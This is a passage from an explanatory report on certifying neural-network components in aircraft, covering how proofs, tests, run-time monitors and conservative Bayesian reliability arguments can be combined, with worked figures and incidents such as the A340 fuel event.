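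The method works with any network and assumes nothing about why it errs. But it requires the new image to be interchangeable with the labelled ones, which successive images from one approach are not. The 99% is also an average over all conditions, so the boxes could miss the runway every time in some rare kind of weather. To reach a miss rate of one in 100,000, engineers would need at least 99,999 labelled images.

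### What authorities have approved

None of these studies was an application for approval. Cima and colleagues state that their text creates no expectation of future certification, and its 2024 edition describes Daedalean's camera system as still on a path to certification. As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have announced approval of a neural network that guides a landing from camera images. The FAA agreed to accept evidence for Collins's cruise level function, but that function's network reads numbers rather than images and gives advice a pilot can ignore.

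An applicant for a vision system would still have to negotiate how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) gives the FAA a list that includes valid data, measured performance, robustness and the use of formal methods, but does not specify how much of each an authority should require at a given level of criticality.

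## How can tests and proofs be combined in one safety argument?

An applicant with a learned component will usually have proofs of a few stated properties and a record of tests. Together they can support a much stronger claim than either can alone, unless the same mistake has undermined both.

### What can be wrong with a proof

Engineers may prove the wrong requirement, like the one that kept the spoilers down on a wet runway, or leave something out of the model. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, for example, no longer held once the model included slow pilots for VerticalCAS or inaccurate position measurements for HorizontalCAS. A valid proof that assumes prompt pilots and perfect sensors may therefore not apply to the aircraft in service.

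Even with the right requirement and a good model, a verifier's result may be false, because verifiers typically treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the program that runs the network rounds at every step. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In single precision, the numbers a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100 million plus 1 rounds back to 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

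In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this gap to break proofs of local robustness. They tested MIPVerify, a tool designed to either prove a property or return a counterexample, on networks that classify digits and small photographs. They darkened an image until the tool could only just verify it as robust, then used the tool to find the permitted variation in which the correct class had the smallest lead. They randomly changed that variation's pixels by up to two ten-millionths, keeping the changes that reduced the lead, until the network gave a wrong answer that the proof was supposed to rule out. Different programs for running the same network round differently, so each needed its own search.

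An aircraft's camera is unlikely to produce such an image by chance, so the finding matters more for the soundness that DO-333 requires. Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc patches and recommend that verifiers account for rounding both in the network and in their own calculations, or that designers use quantized networks, which avoid floating point. An engineer could also calculate the largest possible rounding error and have the verifier prove that the correct class leads by more than that error.

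Whether tests reveal these flaws depends on how the tester decides what counts as a failure.

| Flaw | Tests with expected results taken from the requirement | Tests judged by what happens to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken requirement | Repeat the mistake | Can reveal it if the dangerous situation occurs |
| Model without pilot delay or sensor noise | Usually miss it, because they run the program alone | Can reveal it if they include real pilots and sensors, or realistic models of them |
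| Rounding error in the verifier | Can reveal it on the aircraft's computer, but the affected inputs are very rare | The same |

Simulated tests can share a flaw with the proof. If one team builds both the simulator and the formal model and forgets that water can collect on the camera lens, the tests and the proof will agree, but both will be wrong.

### Proofs for some conditions, tests for the rest

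DO-333 combines the methods by dividing up the objectives, with proof for stated properties and tests for the hardware and integration. With a network, engineers could also divide up the conditions of use. Suppose a proof rules out failure in all but a fraction *w* of real encounters, and tests show that the system fails in at most a fraction *p* of the others. Then

P(failure) ≤ w × p.

If the proof covers 90% of encounters, *w* is 0.1. By the zero-failure rule, about 46,000 failure-free tests drawn from the remaining 10% show with 99% confidence that *p* is below one in 10,000, so the limit on the overall failure probability is one in 100,000. Testing alone would need about 460,000 failure-free encounters to support the same claim.

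To use the formula, engineers have to know how often conditions the proof doesn't cover occur in service. The formula also leaves out the chance that the proof's assumptions, the verifier or the requirement is wrong.

### Confidence that there is no fault

An assessor can express that uncertainty as a doubt *q*, the probability that the component contains a fault despite the proof. A component without a fault never fails, while one with a fault fails on each demand with some unknown probability *p*. The proof is evidence that there is no fault, and tests without failures make a large *p* unlikely if there is one.

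*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), combines the two through conservative Bayesian inference. Experts find it hard to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, so the method asks them for only one or two beliefs. It then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst prediction. In the simplest case, the assessor states only *q*. After *N* tests without a failure,

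P(failure on the next demand) = q × p × (1 − p)^N / (1 − q + q × (1 − p)^N).

A large *p* would almost certainly have caused a failure in the tests, and a tiny *p* hardly matters. The worst case is in between, at about *p* = 1/*N*. At that value, (1 − *p*)^N is about 1/*e*, where *e* is roughly 2.718, and for a small *q* the formula gives about *q*/(*eN*).

If the assessor has a doubt of 0.01 and the component passes a million tests that represent its use in service, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.01/2,718,000, or about 4 in a billion.

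| Evidence | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Proof with a doubt of 1%, no tests | Up to 1 in 100 |
| A million clean tests, no credit for the proof, flat prior | About 1 in a million |
| Both | At most about 4 in a billion |

The middle row relies on the flat prior, so it is not a worst case. If the assessor gives no credit for perfection, the conservative method supports a much weaker claim. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any tests, the expert can safely claim only about one failure in 95 demands. Fifty clean demands improve this to about one in 1,750, but even a million could not improve it beyond one in 2,000. This is because the worst prior puts all of the expert's 99% at exactly that failure rate, which no number of clean tests can rule out. Allowing any chance that the software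 is perfect, however small, removes this limit.

### Predictions for a whole fleet

The chance of failure over an aircraft type's lifetime differs from the chance of failure on the next demand. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note that a component with a 99% chance of having no faults has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it operates. They argue that even 90% confidence would satisfy the FAA's wording that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated during the life of all aeroplanes of a type.

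Few people would accept that argument alone. If the remaining 10% included software that fails on one flight in a hundred, the risk to passengers would be intolerable. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore add evidence from operation, which only has to show that a faulty system would fail rarely enough during the next period of service, rather than demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

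*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), applies this reasoning to certification. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make a hundred million or more. At first, though, the authority needs confidence only in a small fleet for six months. Ten aircraft that each fly five times a day complete about 9,000 flights in that time. With 1,000 clean test flights and a doubt of 0.01, the worst-case chance of a software failure during those months is about 0.7%. If those flights are also free of failures, the worst-case chance for the next 10,000 flights is about 0.25%.

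Rushby and colleagues present this gradual extension as the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice. It fits the history of airliner software well, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address, but they report no answers.

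### Where the number for doubt comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating confidence from how well the checking process usually works. Suppose comparable programs contain an average of half a fault before proof, and proof finds 98% of them. An average of 0.01 faults per program then remains, so the chance that a program has at least one is no more than 1%.

Nobody can be certain how many faults earlier programs had, because a program that has run for years without failing may still contain a fault that no input has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat past products as "quasi-fault-free", with a failure probability very close to zero. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, pursues this idea using the operating experience of similar systems, but neural networks in aircraft have almost no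 such history.

A single failure also invalidates the argument, since a component that has failed cannot be perfect. This excludes most networks that read images, because they make mistakes on their own test sets. Such a network could still qualify if "failure" were defined more narrowly, such as leaving the runway, but then the proof would have to cover that event. We cannot claim that the original ACAS Xu networks are free of collisions, because Bak and Tran found some.

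The calculation also assumes that the million tests represent real use. Salako and Zhao point out that a long run without failures may have a pessimistic explanation, such as a test generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails. The system may instead be perfect, and a proof makes that explanation more credible. But the proof cannot rule out the pessimistic explanation if its model omits the same inputs.

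### Two channels and their shared mistakes

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, by Littlewood and Rushby (2012), allows for such shared mistakes. It analyses systems like the reactor protection at Sizewell B, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. Channel A is complicated and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail to act when safety requires it.

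If A works, the system is safe. If B is perfect, it is safe too. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

This multiplication is not valid for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Whether B is perfect, however, is a fact about the whole program, so it does not depend on how difficult a particular demand is.

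The assessor's estimates of the two probabilities may still depend on each other, for example if a misunderstood safety requirement affected both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a probability *C* that a common mistake makes the whole system fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They consider one in 1,000 a plausible chance that A fails, one in 100 a plausible chance that B is imperfect, and one in 100,000 a plausible value for *C*. Multiplying the two chances and adding *C* gives about two in 100,000. If the figures for A and B each improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would remain just above one in 100,000 because of *C*.

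The same allowance would dominate the result of the earlier worked example. If there is one chance in 100,000 that the proof and the tests share a fatal mistake, the combined figure rises from 4 in a billion to about one in 100,000. More testing of the same kind would not lower that figure. The team would need evidence about the shared assumptions, such as flights with real sensors or a review by people who did not build the model.

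### A verified monitor with a simple backup

An aircraft in flight cannot shut down as a reactor can, so run-time assurance pairs a simple monitor with a backup that can take over from the complicated component. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this design for aircraft systems with complex functions. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor detects danger and switches to the backup in time, and that the backup can recover, but not that the network always behaves safely.

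Littlewood and Rushby extend their formula to this arrangement:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P,

where *F* is the failure rate of the main component, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Suppose tests support a rate of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours for a network, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a shared sensor causes a failure once in 100 million hours. Multiplying the first two figures and adding the third gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, close to the limit for a hazardous condition. The limit for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even with no shared failures, meeting that limit would require the monitor's chance of being imperfect to be no more than one in 100,000, a tenth of the lowest value that Littlewood and Rushby call credible.

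The timing of the switch also needs a proof. Suppose a network steers an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, and a monitor must stop it before a holding line. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop, or 35 metres if the monitor and brakes take a second to react. A designer who forgot the delay could correctly prove that the monitor always acts 25 metres before the line, and the aircraft would still stop 10 metres past it.

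A 2005 incident shows how hard it is to choose what to monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring a property taken from the aircraft's safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

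False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997, the crew of an American Airlines A300 was trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor met its requirement, so a proof that its code satisfied that requirement would have succeeded.

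Monitors suit some learned components better than others. A monitor that checks whether an aircraft stays inside a region proved safe, such as the control envelopes for VerticalCAS, needs only positions and speeds. A monitor for a network that finds the runway in camera images needs another source for the runway's location. If satellite navigation can provide that, the monitor can catch large errors, but the navigation data may not be precise enough to catch small ones or to guide the landing in the network's place.

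According to Littlewood and Rushby, the industry guideline for aircraft systems suggests that a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can provide a Level A function. A learned component might fit in the main channel, since EASA will not initially accept one at Level A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. But EASA does not lower the required level automatically, so the applicant would have to justify the lower level. The FAA's 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

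### One argument for all the evidence

An assurance case can combine proofs, tests and monitors to support top-level claims, which could be the FAA and NASA's Overarching Properties. For the taxiing network, simulations and flight tests could show that staying near the centre line is what the aircraft needs (Intent). A proof could show that the network steers towards the centre line for every image the camera model can produce (Correctness), and a monitor could limit the harm from anything else the network does (Innocuity). Each claim needs its own evidence, so a strong proof of Correctness could not make up for weak evidence of Intent.

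*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that the argument should be as close as possible to a valid deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the lower claims are. Doubt then concerns the truth of the claims, not the logic connecting them. The paper also proposes that the case record every defeater raised and how the team dealt with it. For the taxiing network, one defeater might be that the camera model never generates images of a wet runway. The team could answer it with images of wet runways, or restrict the operational design domain to dry ones.

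Small doubts can add up in a large safety case. Damour and colleagues' argument for ACAS Xu had 120 elements. If the conclusion depended on all of them and each had one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, the total doubt could reach 12%. Even with that much doubt, after a million tests without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference would give a worst-case chance of failure on the next demand of about 5 in 100 million. *Assurance 2.0* proposes using confidence in a claim such as "the system has no faults" as an input to this calculation. The result is only as reliable as the estimates of doubt, and a precise number may make them look better founded than they are.

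### Proof, data or architecture

Some engineers want a proof wherever a specification exists. The ACAS Xu networks are their best example, because a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters would usually have missed a kind of collision that the backward search found. A proof also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, whereas a failure rate measured over one region's traffic may be wrong for another's. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that a claim that a product has no faults remains valid when the product moves to a new use, as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same.

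Others put more trust in representative data and service experience. They can point out that nobody has a complete specification of what a runway looks like, and that a test flight includes wet tarmac, vibration and sensor faults even if nobody thought to model them. Data can also show that a network performs well, while a proof may establish only that it avoids certain mistakes. The record of airliner software supports this position, although most of those programs were conventional and their developers had also reviewed them closely.

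Engineers who rely on architecture accept that neither testing nor proof may ever settle whether a large network is safe. They would rather verify a few hundred lines of monitor code than millions of weights, and if the monitor and backup stay the same, they can replace the network without repeating the whole proof. Aircraft already use redundancy to survive the failure of an engine or a computer. The A340 and A300 incidents are the best evidence against relying too heavily on this approach, because in both cases the problem was how the designers had specified the monitoring.

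These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each applies to a different kind of component. Proof suits a network with a few inputs and a clear definition of safety, data suit one that has to recognize things nobody can define, and architecture suits one whose dangerous outputs a simpler system can detect and correct. The positions conflict mainly over components that fall between these cases, such as a landing system that is partly provable and partly monitored.

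Nobody has published how often software with a completed proof later turned out to have a dangerous fault, or how often run-time monitors missed one. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that there was no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection. Without such figures, one assessor can put the probability of imperfection at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000, and their calculated risks will differ by a factor of a hundred. Better records could narrow that gap.

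### Is there a rule for weighing proof against test?

As of early October 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published a rule for how much testing a proof can replace. DO-333, EASA's learning assurance objectives and the recommendations by Agogino and colleagues all describe kinds of evidence, but they don't specify how much of one kind can substitute for another. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreed guidance at all for learned components at Levels A and B.

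The software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, according to Bishop and colleagues, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough. Regulators accepted the software based on evidence about its development and extensive analysis of its code, before statistical tests had confirmed that figure.

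Britain's nuclear safety principles now require a check of the finished software by an independent team and an independent assessment of the test programme. If the development process has weaknesses, the developers must compensate with measures that target them. A study group set up after Sizewell B also discussed a principle of being "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this principle when Bishop and colleagues published their paper.
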